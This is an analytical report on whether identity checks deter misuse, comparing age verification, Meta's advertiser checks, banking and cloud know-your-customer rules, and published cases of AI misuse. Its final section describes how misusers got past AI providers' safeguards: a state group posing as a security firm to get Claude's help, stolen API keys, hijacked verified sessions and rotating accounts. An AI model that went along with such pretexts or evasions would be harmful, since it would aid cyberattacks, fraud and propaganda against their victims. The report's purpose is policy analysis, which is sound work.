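The researchers inferred VPN use from the time people in the affected states still spent on blocked sites, and some of that time may have been spent on a page announcing the closure. The records exclude private browsing, which many people use for pornography, and 87% of the devices were desktop computers. People who let a company record their browsing may care less about privacy than most, so actual avoidance could be higher.

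These users had much easier alternatives than someone looking for help with a crime. The competing sites were free and offered much the same thing, and the laws threatened fines for websites, not for viewers. Someone who leaves a leading AI model to misuse another may have to accept a weaker one.

### Britain after July 2025

The fall was larger in Britain, where Pornhub reported a 77% drop in visits since July 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *Age checks in the UK result in a 77% decrease in visits*. Using estimates from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb, Ofcom found that daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites fell by only about a third. As in the United States, use of the best-known site fell much more than total use.

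Some of the missing visitors were probably using VPNs. Similarweb counts people who switch on a VPN during a visit, but not those who connected beforehand. Ofcom estimates that 2.2 million people in Britain now use a VPN app on a typical day, up from 1.2 million before 25 July 2025. Its earlier figures, from a different supplier, had suggested that the surge largely faded. *UK age verification law drove VPN downloads above 800,000 a month*, published by Compare the Cloud, cites a count by the publisher Cybernews in which monthly downloads passed two million in August 2025 and were close to 800,000 by April 2026. Daily use can stay high while downloads fall, because a person who downloads an app once can keep using it. Nobody knows how many of the extra million daily users wanted to avoid age checks.

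Total use probably fell, though by less than a third. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity, 47% of adults who watched pornography said they had cut down since the checks began. People may exaggerate such claims, but the traffic data also indicate a fall.

One reason for the difference between the two countries may be how many sites complied. All ten of the most popular sites in Britain introduced age checks, while two of the three largest in the United States ignored the state laws. Ofcom has investigated the companies behind 88 sites, and 73% of those sites have since added checks or blocked British users. The largest fine it has reported was £1.35 million. The comparison is rough because the British and American studies measured different things, but it suggests that fewer users move to other sites when the obvious alternatives must also check ages.

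People can still use lesser-known sites that don't check age. Ofcom found checks on around 90% of the busiest sites it examined, but on a quarter or fewer of the less-visited ones. Visits rose at ten of 17 sites without checks, and one went from nearly 10,000 daily visitors to about 25,000. Small sites have a commercial reason not to comply, since a check may drive their visitors to a competitor.

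### Friction for children

Supporters of the laws can fairly object that the laws are not aimed at adults with VPNs. A check that fails to stop determined users could still protect a child who clicks on a link out of curiosity.

Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026) gives this argument some support. Between October 2025 and March 2026, researchers tracked the devices of 701 British children aged 8 to 14, with their knowledge. In a month, 8% of the children visited a pornography site, but half of those visited only sites with age checks. Sixty-five percent of visits lasted less than ten seconds, apparently because many children left when they met a check.

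Five children who visited pornography sites had also taken part in an earlier phase of the research. Their combined visits to Pornhub fell from 122 before it introduced checks to eight afterwards. But one, a 14-year-old boy who had previously used only Pornhub, visited 25 sites in the later phase. His total time rose from 26 minutes to an hour, and he spent nearly half of that hour on one site without a check. Five children are far too few to estimate the effect of the checks, and the researchers could not compare the two full samples because they had changed their methods between phases.

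The remaining use was concentrated in a small group. A tenth of the children who visited these sites accounted for 78% of the time spent on them. This excludes one child who spent almost 16 hours on such sites in a month, more than all the others combined. If AI misuse is similarly concentrated, an identity check could turn away most of the people who attempt it and still leave most of the harm.

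Checks can also fail to stop ordinary teenagers. In December 2025, 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds visited at least one of Britain's three most popular dating apps, the same share as in May. The samples were small, and some visits may have ended at an age check, but users spent an average of one to four hours on each app that month, which suggests that some got in. Some of the dating services Ofcom examined did not yet test whether the camera was showing a live face.

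### Stolen identity documents

Many adults stay away because they don't trust the checks. Ofcom surveyed people who had given up online pornography and did not plan to return because of concerns about proving their age. Of these, 94% cited worries about personal data, and 71% distrusted the companies that carry out the checks. In a separate Ofcom study, one adult said they would never give passport details to "a random website".

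Users have some reason to worry about submitting ID for age checks. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers had broken into the systems of a customer-service contractor, 5CA. The Record reported that photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs may have been exposed. The contractor held the photos because it reviewed users' appeals against decisions about their age. A trade body for age-verification companies, apparently referring to this case, told Ofcom that the contractor's system was not designed for such sensitive data.

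A much larger breach followed at IDScan, an American company that checks documents for businesses. In September 2026 a criminal marketplace advertised more than 153 million scans of American and Canadian driving licences (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*). IDScan confirmed that intruders might have copied customer information, including names and licence numbers. It later put the number of stolen licences at 13 to 15 million or more (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). The company was still investigating, so the true total may be well above its estimate.

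Entertainment venues, car-rental firms and cannabis shops had scanned the licences, and IDScan stored the scans for them in its cloud. A rental firm may need a copy of a customer's licence, but a venue that only checks age has little use for the scan afterwards. McConvey (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*, expected the theft to renew debate about whether companies should store raw images at all.

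Some companies say they already keep much less. One pornography service told Ofcom that its contractor deletes face images and identity documents within an hour, and two social media services say they process faces entirely on the user's own device. Deleting documents quickly leaves little for a thief to take, but it also leaves less for investigators. A provider that wants to trace a misuser six months later must keep some record of who passed the check, or rely on a contractor that does.

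A breach can also weaken later checks, as with the stolen Korean registration numbers. Criminals can use a real name and licence number to open accounts, although a live selfie makes this harder.

### Proving an age without revealing a name

Cryptography can check one fact about a person without collecting others. A simple scheme uses a hash function, which converts any input into a string of characters from which the input is practically impossible to recover.

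Suppose a government office knows that Anna is 25. It picks a random secret, s, which it keeps. It gives her the result of hashing s once, and a signed certificate containing the result of hashing s 26 times. To prove that she is at least 18, Anna hashes her value seven more times and sends the result to a website, along with the certificate. The website hashes it 18 more times. That makes 26 hashes in total (1 + 7 + 18), so the final value matches the one in the certificate.

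Ben is 17, so his certificate contains his own secret hashed 18 times. To pass the same test, he would have to send the secret itself, but the office gave him only its first hash. The website learns that Anna is at least 18, but not that she is 25.

In this scheme, Anna shows the same certificate everywhere, so websites that compare records can link her visits. A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, prevents this. Anna's software proves that she holds a valid signed credential with a birth date at least 18 years ago, without showing the credential. It produces a new proof each time, and websites cannot match one proof with another.

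The European Commission published a first version of an age-verification app in July 2025. The app tells a website only that its user is over the required age. To prevent websites from linking a user's visits, the design gives each user a batch of single-use proofs, and the Commission planned to add zero-knowledge proofs later.

People may refuse to verify their age even when the system protects their privacy. The Free Speech Coalition's *The Real Effect of State Age Verification Laws* states that fewer than 2% of French adults were willing to do so even under a "double anonymous" system, in which the website doesn't learn who the visitor is and the checker doesn't learn which website they want to visit. The coalition represents the pornography industry, which opposes these laws, and it doesn't explain how it got the figure. But Louisiana's experience also suggests that limiting what a website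 learns isn't enough to keep its visitors. They may not understand or trust the protection, or they may prefer a site with no check.

### Bans without names

Proof of age does little to control misuse of AI. If a provider cannot link one proof to another, a banned user can return with a new one, and one adult could supply proofs for hundreds of accounts.

A personhood credential deals with this better. Researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities proposed the idea in 2024. An issuer checks that each applicant is a real person and gives them only one credential, which contains a secret, k. For each service, the user's software then calculates a name:

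pseudonym = hash(k, name of service)

Anna always gets the same pseudonym at one AI company, so if the company bans it, she can't simply open another account. At a second company she has a different pseudonym, and the two companies cannot tell that both belong to her. A zero-knowledge proof shows each company that the person using the pseudonym has a valid credential.

| | Identity document | Proof of age | Personhood credential |
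|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | High | Very low | Very low |
| Durability | High | Low | High |
| Can companies share a ban? | Yes | No | No |
| What a thief could take from the AI company | Names and documents, if kept | Almost nothing | Pseudonyms |

Personhood credentials therefore preserve the threat of a ban but remove most of the threat of arrest. In the earlier example, where fair monitoring detects 10% of misuse, an identity check produced an expected penalty of $900. Suppose losing access to a model would cost the misuser $2,000 and the company bans 90% of those it detects. An anonymous but durable ban then adds an expected cost of $180 (0.10 × 0.90 × $2,000). That is much less than $900, but it doesn't depend on a prosecutor taking the case. For a misuser the police would never pursue, the ban may be the only penalty that matters in either system.

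A ban is a weak penalty for someone who needs the model only once. A person who wants help with a single serious attack may not care about losing the account afterwards, and investigators would have only a pseudonym to work with. A banned person can also move to another company, which has no way to recognise them.

Designers could allow the person behind a pseudonym to be identified under a court order, as the Chinese identity layer for AI agents does. This makes users traceable again, but they must then trust the organisation that can unlock their identities, and a thief who breaks into it could expose everyone at once.

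Another difficulty is that someone who loses a phone needs a replacement credential. If the replacement contains a new secret, it produces new pseudonyms, and old bans no longer apply. A banned user could then evade the ban by reporting a working phone as lost. The issuer can limit replacements or keep a backup of each secret, but the backup would let it calculate every pseudonym a person uses.

Cryptography also doesn't prevent people from lending or selling their credentials. A seller with only one credential would lose access to a service if the buyer got that credential banned, which should raise the price. But someone who never uses AI would lose nothing if an AI company banned their credential, so they might sell it cheaply.

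## Customer checks in advertising, banking and cloud computing

Fraudulent advertisers, money launderers and chip smugglers are breaking the law, unlike most people who avoid age checks. They expect checks and plan how to get past them. They resemble organised misusers of AI more closely than angry commenters or curious teenagers do.

### Scam adverts at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sells most adverts to anyone with a user account. Opening an account takes only a name, a birthdate, and an email address or phone number, and Meta may never verify the name or birthdate. A banned fraudster can sign up again. In December 2025, Reuters described internal documents in which Meta's staff studied what would happen if every advertiser had to pass an identity check (republished in the insurance trade publication Carrier Management, 2025).

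Meta had a chance to measure the effect of verifying advertisers in Taiwan, which passed a law in 2023 requiring platforms to verify people who advertised financial products. In 2024 regulators extended the requirement to all advertisers. Meta's staff wrote that the company would be fined $180,000 for every unverified scam advert. They calculated that the fines could exceed Meta's total profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply.

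In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam adverts by as much as 29% in Taiwan and Singapore, which has a similar rule. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reports that, over a year, investment scam adverts fell by 96% and adverts that impersonate someone fell by 94%. But the ministry counted only those two kinds of scam, and Taiwan also began scanning adverts with its own AI system and opened a portal where citizens could report them. Meta's figure is probably closer to the effect of the identity check alone, although it covers only the immediate effect and is the best result, not an average.

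Verified advertisers also broke the rules. Before the change, about 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan violated its policies on false advertising or banned products, and unverified advertisers ran twice as much of the violating advertising as verified ones. Worldwide, verified advertisers accounted for 55% of Meta's revenue in 2024. If the split in Taiwan was similar, more than a tenth of verified advertising broke the rules, as did roughly a quarter of unverified advertising. So a ban on unverified advertisers would also exclude many honest businesses that could not or would not complete the check.

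Much of the harm moved abroad. Advertisers can target several countries at once, and when the new rule kept an unverified advertiser out of Taiwan, Meta's software automatically showed the same adverts more often to people elsewhere. According to the documents, the harm moved along with the revenue, but Reuters gives no figure for how much. The worldwide reduction in scams was therefore smaller than Taiwan's results suggest.

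A reporter who planned a small test scam campaign also found that the rules differed by country (Taipei Times, 2025). The reporter obtained several advertising accounts and prepared to buy about $300 worth of adverts. Meta's system blocked the reporter from targeting Taiwan and Singapore, so the reporter chose the United States, Britain, the European Union, India and Brazil instead.

Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion. It could also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by turning away unverified advertisers, or about $7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. According to the documents, it decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, denied that the company had tried to stall or weaken regulation. He said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and that other tools had more effect. He also pointed to a 50% fall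 in users' reports of scams over the past year.

Outsiders find it hard to check such claims. When Japanese regulators began searching Meta's public library of adverts for scams, Meta staff ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. Stone correctly said that this removed the scams from the platform too, but it also removed them from the sample that regulators were using to judge the rest of Meta's adverts.

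Newer evidence shows that scam adverts remain common in Europe. Consumer groups reported nearly 900 suspect adverts to Meta, TikTok and Google between December 2025 and March 2026, and the companies took down only 27% of them (EMARKETER, *Scam ads rampant on major platforms despite EU crackdown*). In December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from fraudulent adverts. These adverts had attracted billions of views in the EU (Kitson, 2026, *European Commission says Meta still allows millions of fraudulent adverts*). The Commission wants better advertiser verification (Abdullahi, 2026, *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*).

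### How banks check their customers

Supporters of verification at Meta and AI companies often point to banking, where "know your customer" rules began. A bank must verify who the customer is. If the customer is a company, the bank must also find its beneficial owner, the real person who owns or controls it, and understand what the account is for. El Harras and Salahddine (2025), in *Tracking financial crime through code and law*, trace these duties to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering.

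Banks continue to monitor customers after an account opens. Software flags unusual transactions, and staff decide which look suspicious. If the bank cannot find an innocent explanation, it reports the customer to a national financial intelligence unit. Investigators know whom to look for because of the identity check, but the bank usually has to notice something odd first.

American law developed in roughly the opposite order. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, explain that Congress first made banks keep records and report cash transactions above $10,000 in 1970. Customers responded by splitting large sums into smaller ones, so Congress banned that practice. Lawmakers realised that stricter scrutiny of banks might push dirty money towards other businesses, and in 1994 they tightened the rules for firms that transfer or exchange money. Banks resisted a general duty to investigate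 their customers until the attacks of September 2001 made opposition politically difficult.

### Shopping for an anonymous company

Criminals can hide behind a shell company, which does no real business but can own property and hold a bank account. Corporate service providers set up and sell these companies, and FATF's rules require each company to be traceable to its real owner. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether the providers comply.

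*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) gives the results of an experiment that researchers ran twice, ten years apart. In the first round, they invented 21 international consultants and sent 7,146 emails in their names to almost 3,800 providers in more than 170 countries and territories. Each email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the provider needed. They randomly varied the customer's nationality and the wording, so that some customers looked ordinary and others looked like corrupt officials or financiers of terrorism.

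| Provider's response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 61% | 62% |
| Refused | 10% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified photo ID | 10% | 6% |
| Asked for photo ID without certification | 10% | 9% |
| Asked for no ID | 9% | 10% |

The second-round figures add up to slightly more than 100% in the original too. Among providers that replied, the share that asked for no identification was 22% in the first round and about a quarter in the second. The two lists of providers differed, so the small rise may not reflect a real change, but there was no visible improvement after a decade of stricter rules.

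A criminal needs to find only one careless provider. If each email has a chance p of producing an offer without ID, then

expected number of emails = 1/p

chance of at least one offer after n emails = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the first round p was 0.086, so a customer would need about 12 emails on average. If providers answer independently, 25 emails would give about a 90% chance of success. A customer would need more than 25 emails on average in offshore tax havens, compared with about ten in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, likewise found that providers in tax havens followed the rules more often. Few American providers replied, but more than 40% of those that did asked for no ID.

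The experiment recorded only what providers wrote in emails, so some might still have asked for a passport before completing a sale. Others may have ignored an email because the customer looked dangerous, but if many had done so, suspicious customers should have received noticeably fewer replies than ordinary ones.

Sharman (2014), in *Global Shell Games*, reports that providers' replies and demands for ID varied little between obviously high-risk customers and others. Customers with apparent links to terrorism were a partial exception. According to the team's original report, also called *Global Shell Games*, providers were less likely to answer them or offer them an anonymous company.

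Banks did little better. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real shell companies with different risk profiles and asked the world's internationally connected banks to open accounts for them. The banks treated high- and low-risk companies almost alike. The amount of money a company offered also had little effect on their response, which suggests that staff were following a routine without weighing profit against risk. An AI company could easily do the same, asking applicants how they plan to use its models but not acting on the answers.

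### Stand-ins and hired account holders

A provider that examines every passport may still examine the wrong person's, because someone who wants to hide their ownership of a company can pay a nominee to appear as its owner. Several governments have responded by creating public registers of beneficial owners, but these are unreliable if the entries aren't checked. Findley and colleagues found that Britain's register, whose entries included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", required no proof.

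Criminals also recruit people, known as money mules, to receive stolen money in their own bank accounts and pass it on, or to open an account and hand over the login. Many are students or people short of cash, with genuine documents and no criminal record, so a bank checking their identity has no reason to reject them. The bank is more likely to catch them later, for example when a large sum arrives in a rarely used account and leaves within minutes.

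Police who trace the money first find the mule, the person whose bank account was used, which gives the recruiter some protection. The mule may lose the account or face prosecution, and will want to be paid for that risk. The identity check can therefore add no more to a criminal's costs than the price of hiring a mule. The same limit applies to AI accounts, for which sellers already offer stand-ins to pass the check.

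### How much dirty money gets caught?

Critics of anti-money-laundering rules often cite Ronald Pol's estimate in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. In a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), he estimates that authorities intercept about $3 billion a year out of roughly $3 trillion in criminal funds. He estimates that banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, a hundred times as much as the authorities recover.

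Other estimates are higher but still low. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Illicit money* (2011) says authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of illicit financial flows. Between 2010 and 2014, EU countries provisionally seized about 2.2% of estimated criminal proceeds each year and ultimately confiscated 1.1%, according to the Irish Examiner's *Europol report shows €2.4bn out of €110bn criminal assets frozen*. A later estimate, in Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion*, put seizures at 2.2% to 4.4%.

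None of these percentages is very reliable, because nobody knows how much money criminals make. Europol's *Criminal asset recovery in the EU* reports that most member states did not keep central statistics on what they seized. Pol's abstract describes the data as poorly validated.

Seizures are a poor measure of deterrence. If customer checks persuaded every launderer to give up, banks would have no dirty money to intercept, and the seizure rate would make the checks look ineffective. The rate also depends on the work of police and courts. But a confiscation rate of 1.1% does show that criminals who go ahead rarely lose much, although a gang can still lose everything in a single case.

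Judge and Kashyap think the American system is clearly better than having no rules but falls far short of what is possible. They also describe a conflict between catching dirty money, protecting civil liberties and letting everyone use financial services. Someone without the right documents may be unable to open an account, and the rules can fall hardest on minor offenders. Judge and Kashyap cite research by Tino Cuéllar, who found that prosecutors in the 1990s often added money-laundering charges to low-level drug cases, which led to much longer sentences.

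The proposal *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites finance as proof that traceability deters misuse, but nobody has measured the deterrent effect in finance well.

### Checks on cloud customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (2023), proposed extending the banks' approach to cloud companies, which rent out the computing power used to train and run AI models. These companies would identify customers who rent more than a certain amount, keep records on them and report high-risk ones to the US government. Egan and Heim noted that a cloud company can cut off a suspicious customer at any time, which a chip company cannot do once it has sold its chips.

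A draft rule published by the US Commerce Department in January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Companies with a good enough programme for detecting abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks, so officials evidently saw monitoring as a possible substitute. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement, and the department appears not to have issued a final rule.

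American export rules still did not directly cover cloud access in July 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 partly changed this. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A data centre's owner therefore has to know who its largest customers are. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

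Sellers of AI chips are supposed to look for warning signs, such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business, and may not deliberately avoid learning what the buyer intends to do. But buyers can hide behind shell companies, and although there are only a few major distributors, they sell to many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald rate thorough customer checks as moderately effective. They rate inspecting the chips in person higher, and comparing a buyer's stated purpose with its line of business lower.

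Inspections can fail too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that they arranged for dummy servers to be fitted with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers, to replace machines already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Someone willing to do that would have little trouble supplying a plausible company registration.

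### A few large customers or a billion small ones

Thorough checks are more practical for large customers because there are fewer of them. A cloud company could afford to spend $10,000 investigating each of its 1,000 biggest customers, which would total $10 million. A supplier that Meta consulted wanted at least $20 to check each advertiser. At that price, checking a billion chatbot users would cost $20 billion, and each check would be far shallower. Automated checks on individuals are probably cheaper than checks on advertisers, but an AI company would still have to check a vast number of harmless people to find each dangerous one.

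A large customer also has more to lose, since it may have offices, contracts and a reputation. It cannot easily return under a new name when it needs thousands of chips. In the terms used for online identity, it is already traceable and durable before any identity check.

Checks on large cloud customers can help to stop a foreign military or a reckless developer from training a powerful model. But a fraudster who wants a chatbot to write convincing emails needs very little computing power, as does someone who rents a single machine to run an open-weight model. If the threshold for a check is high enough to exempt ordinary businesses, it will exempt these people too.

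The largest customer may also not be the one who misuses the service. A company that rents computing power or buys access to a model can resell it to thousands of others. The provider then knows the company but not its users, unless the provider requires the company to check them and verifies that it does. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditors could examine how much computing power cloud providers supply to each customer, but they describe this as a new method that nobody yet uses to enforce export controls.

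### Coverage, monitoring and liability

Taiwan's rule protected people in Taiwan, but Meta's staff concluded that the company would only move scams to other countries unless it enforced verification globally. Fraudsters can also switch companies. Check My Ads, a campaign group that wants US states to require advertiser checks, blames this on the lack of a common standard (*Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams*, 2026). The shell-company experiment suggests that nearly all providers have to check ID before the checks inconvenience a determined customer. If only 2% of providers asked for no ID and the rest always insisted on it, a customer would still find one of the 2% after 50 emails on average.

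Identity checks also do little unless the company monitors customers afterwards and acts on what it finds. Horwitz and Tham report that Meta's systems flagged much of the fraudulent advertising on its platforms, but the company banned an advertiser only when it was at least 95% certain of fraud. When it was less certain, it charged suspected advertisers higher prices to discourage them. A scammer with a valid passport could therefore keep advertising while under suspicion, as long as the scam earned more than the surcharge. Meta's spokesman said that the documents gave a selective picture of its approach. The chip trade has a similar weakness, because sellers check customers before the sale and those checks cannot show where the chips go afterwards.

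Monitoring and enforcement cost money, so a company's own incentives matter a great deal. In the shell-company experiment, telling providers about the international rules did not make them more likely to comply, even when the email mentioned penalties. When the customer offered to pay extra for secrecy, providers demanded certified ID much less often. But American providers did respond to an email's false claim that the US tax authority enforced the rules. They seem to have cared more about whether a credible agency would impose a penalty than about whether one existed.

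Judge and Kashyap report a similar contrast in American finance. Banks, which regulators examine closely, invest more in compliance than money-transfer businesses and seem to follow the rules better. The tax authority supervises money-transfer businesses, but only weakly. The comparison doesn't prove that supervision causes the difference, since banks are also larger and have more to lose.

Meta complied in Taiwan once disobeying looked more expensive than leaving the market, and the European Commission may now create a similar incentive on a larger scale. Markovic (2026), in *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*, reports that the company could be fined up to 6% of its annual turnover. Based on its 2024 revenue, the maximum fine would be about $9.9 billion, almost exactly what Meta's staff thought worldwide verification might cost in expenses and a year's lost sales.

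## Known cases of AI misuse and what an identity check would have changed

AI companies publish accounts of some of the misuse they discover. In each case, an identity check might have deterred the user, kept them out, made them easier to trace afterwards, or done nothing. The companies rarely disclose the name an account was registered under, so most conclusions about what a check would have changed are inferences.

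### Accounts in a true name

In January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a decorated American soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before it exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Police concluded from his ChatGPT queries that he had used the chatbot to help plan the attack, according to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025).

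The Las Vegas Cybertruck suspect probably used his own ChatGPT account, since he left notes explaining himself. A passport check could hardly have deterred him, because someone who plans to die has little reason to fear prosecution or a ban. It would not have helped investigators much either, because they had his laptop and phone. He could also easily have found the information elsewhere. According to The Star's *Las Vegas Cybertruck suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast, police say* (2025), OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him warnings and information that was already public on the internet.

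Some businesses also misuse AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of about 70 fake news websites that published at least 8,913 articles and took different political sides depending on who was paying. Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. It also linked a technology company in Istanbul to a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, with roughly a thousand fake social media accounts.

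Both firms were real companies, so they could have passed a business check with a genuine registration number and an employee's passport. But firms like these sell their clients the ability to deny involvement, and they may have ordinary business to lose if they are exposed. A file linking the account to the firm might therefore worry them more than it would worry a professional criminal.

### False and undisclosed names

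In 2025 a criminal used Claude to steal data from organisations and threatened to publish it unless they paid. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) estimates that the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. If one victim in ten had paid the minimum, the criminal would have made about $127,500. In the earlier example with fair monitoring, an identity check added $600 to the expected penalty, which would make little difference to someone expecting to make $127,500.

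The same report describes a person in Britain who sold ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have written it without Claude. This seller looks easier to deter, because British police could make an arrest, each sale brought in little, and a weaker AI model might not have been good enough to write the ransomware. However, the seller already did business through a hidden website and encrypted email, and might have been as careful when getting an account.

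Hackers working for a government have much less to fear from being identified. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and some of the attempts succeeded, according to *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (The Hacker News, 2025). It persuaded Claude that it was a cybersecurity firm doing defensive testing, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

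If Anthropic had asked for proof that the firm existed, the group might have had to drop that story or spend time preparing a better one. But a government can issue genuine passports in invented names and register real companies. It is also unlikely to prosecute people for work it ordered, so tracing them would rarely lead to punishment.

North Korean workers have used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at foreign technology companies under false identities, earning money for their government. Anthropic found that about 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with holding a job. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* also includes a case of deceptive IT workers.

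These workers already know how to get past identity checks because employers run them too. Some have had help from Americans. In July 2025 a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for her part in a scheme that used the stolen identities of 68 Americans to place workers at more than 300 companies. A check at an AI company would add work for the organisers of such a scheme, but they could probably pass it with the same documents and accomplices.

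In October 2026, OpenAI reported a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America and produced fake leaked documents, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI rated the campaigns 5 and 4 on a six-point impact scale, on which few operations rise above 2.

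*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that both groups hid their locations with VPNs and that OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. A document check might have kept out operators who had only Russian or Iranian papers. But the research centre employed people in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The Russian operators could have asked these employees to open accounts for work, and the employees would have seen nothing wrong with the request.

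Iranian propagandists got past a weaker check at Anthropic by registering with foreign phone numbers. A passport is harder to get than a phone number, so a document check would probably have stopped some of them.

One person in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts in rotation to produce fake political news. A rule of one account per verified person might not have stopped this, because one account might have produced all the headlines over a longer period. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, and the operator's software produced them in batches of 15, which makes about 100 batches, or three or four per account. The rule might have done more good by making a ban last, since Anthropic expects the operator to try to return.

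### Stolen access

An identity check is least effective against people who steal access from a customer who has already passed it. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that it accused of using customers' stolen API keys to misuse its Azure OpenAI service and of selling access to others. An API key lets a program use a paid service without anyone logging in. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said that people had used the scheme to make fake intimate images of celebrities.

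Anthropic reports a similar case from the spring of 2026. A French-speaking activist attacked political parties, media organisations and think tanks for a month, using only stolen keys to reach Claude. The activist got into at least 14 of the 42 targets. In another case, criminals stole a key from a victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

The owner of a stolen key may have shown a genuine passport and done nothing wrong. Anthropic notes that using the key helps hide the thief, because the activity appears to come from the owner. Investigators who rely on the identity file will therefore start with the wrong person, as they might have with stolen Korean registration numbers. Stolen keys may also become more valuable if document checks make new accounts harder to open.

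Some criminals get past identity checks by taking over a session that someone else has verified. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that tricked people into completing a genuine check on another service and then took over the session. The group wanted financial and commercial accounts, but it also attacked about 30 AI companies, so it might well try this on an AI service.

### Ten cases compared

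An asterisk marks an inference.

| Case | Name on the account | How it came to light | Likely effect of a document check | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas explosion, 2025 | His own* | Police review afterwards | None* | Web search |
| Data extortion, 2025 | Undisclosed | Anthropic's threat hunting* | Small extra cost* | Other coding models* |
| British ransomware seller, 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Possible deterrence* | Weaker models* |
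| North Korean workers, 2025 | Undisclosed; false identities at work | Public reporting and shared intelligence | Small extra cost* | Open-weight models* |
| Chinese state-sponsored intrusions, 2025 | Undisclosed; posed as a security firm | Anthropic's monitoring* | Delay at most* | Other models and human hackers* |
| Microsoft's stolen keys, 2024–25 | Stolen | Microsoft's investigation | None* | Open-weight image models* |
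| French-speaking activist, 2026 | Stolen | Undisclosed | None* | Other coding models* |
| French advertising agency, 2025–26 | The firm's own* | Anthropic's investigation | Easier tracing, possible deterrence* | Open-weight models* |
| Bangladeshi fake news, 2026 | Undisclosed; 29 accounts | Anthropic's investigation | A more lasting ban* | Open-weight models* |
| Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, 2026 | Undisclosed; hidden locations | OpenAI's investigation* | Exclusion of some operators* | Open-weight models and human writers* |

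An identity check might have deterred the ransomware seller and the advertising agency. It might also have kept out or slowed some of the influence operators. It would not have affected the thieves in the two cases of stolen keys.

### Finding the misuse

There is no sign that an identity document led to the discovery of any of these cases. Anthropic discovered others through automated analysis of conversations or tips from outside. For example, All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian influence in Africa, alerted it to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Discovery can be slow, as when a Chinese hacker used Claude in a nine-month campaign of attacks on Vietnamese organisations.

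Anthropic can sometimes identify a user without an identity document by looking closely at the account. The Iranian propagandists hid their locations but repeatedly mentioned their institutions and jobs in conversation. Anthropic also identified two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group as computing undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job at a security company. So the chance of linking a detected act to a person (a in the formula) may already be fairly high for careless offenders who use an account heavily.

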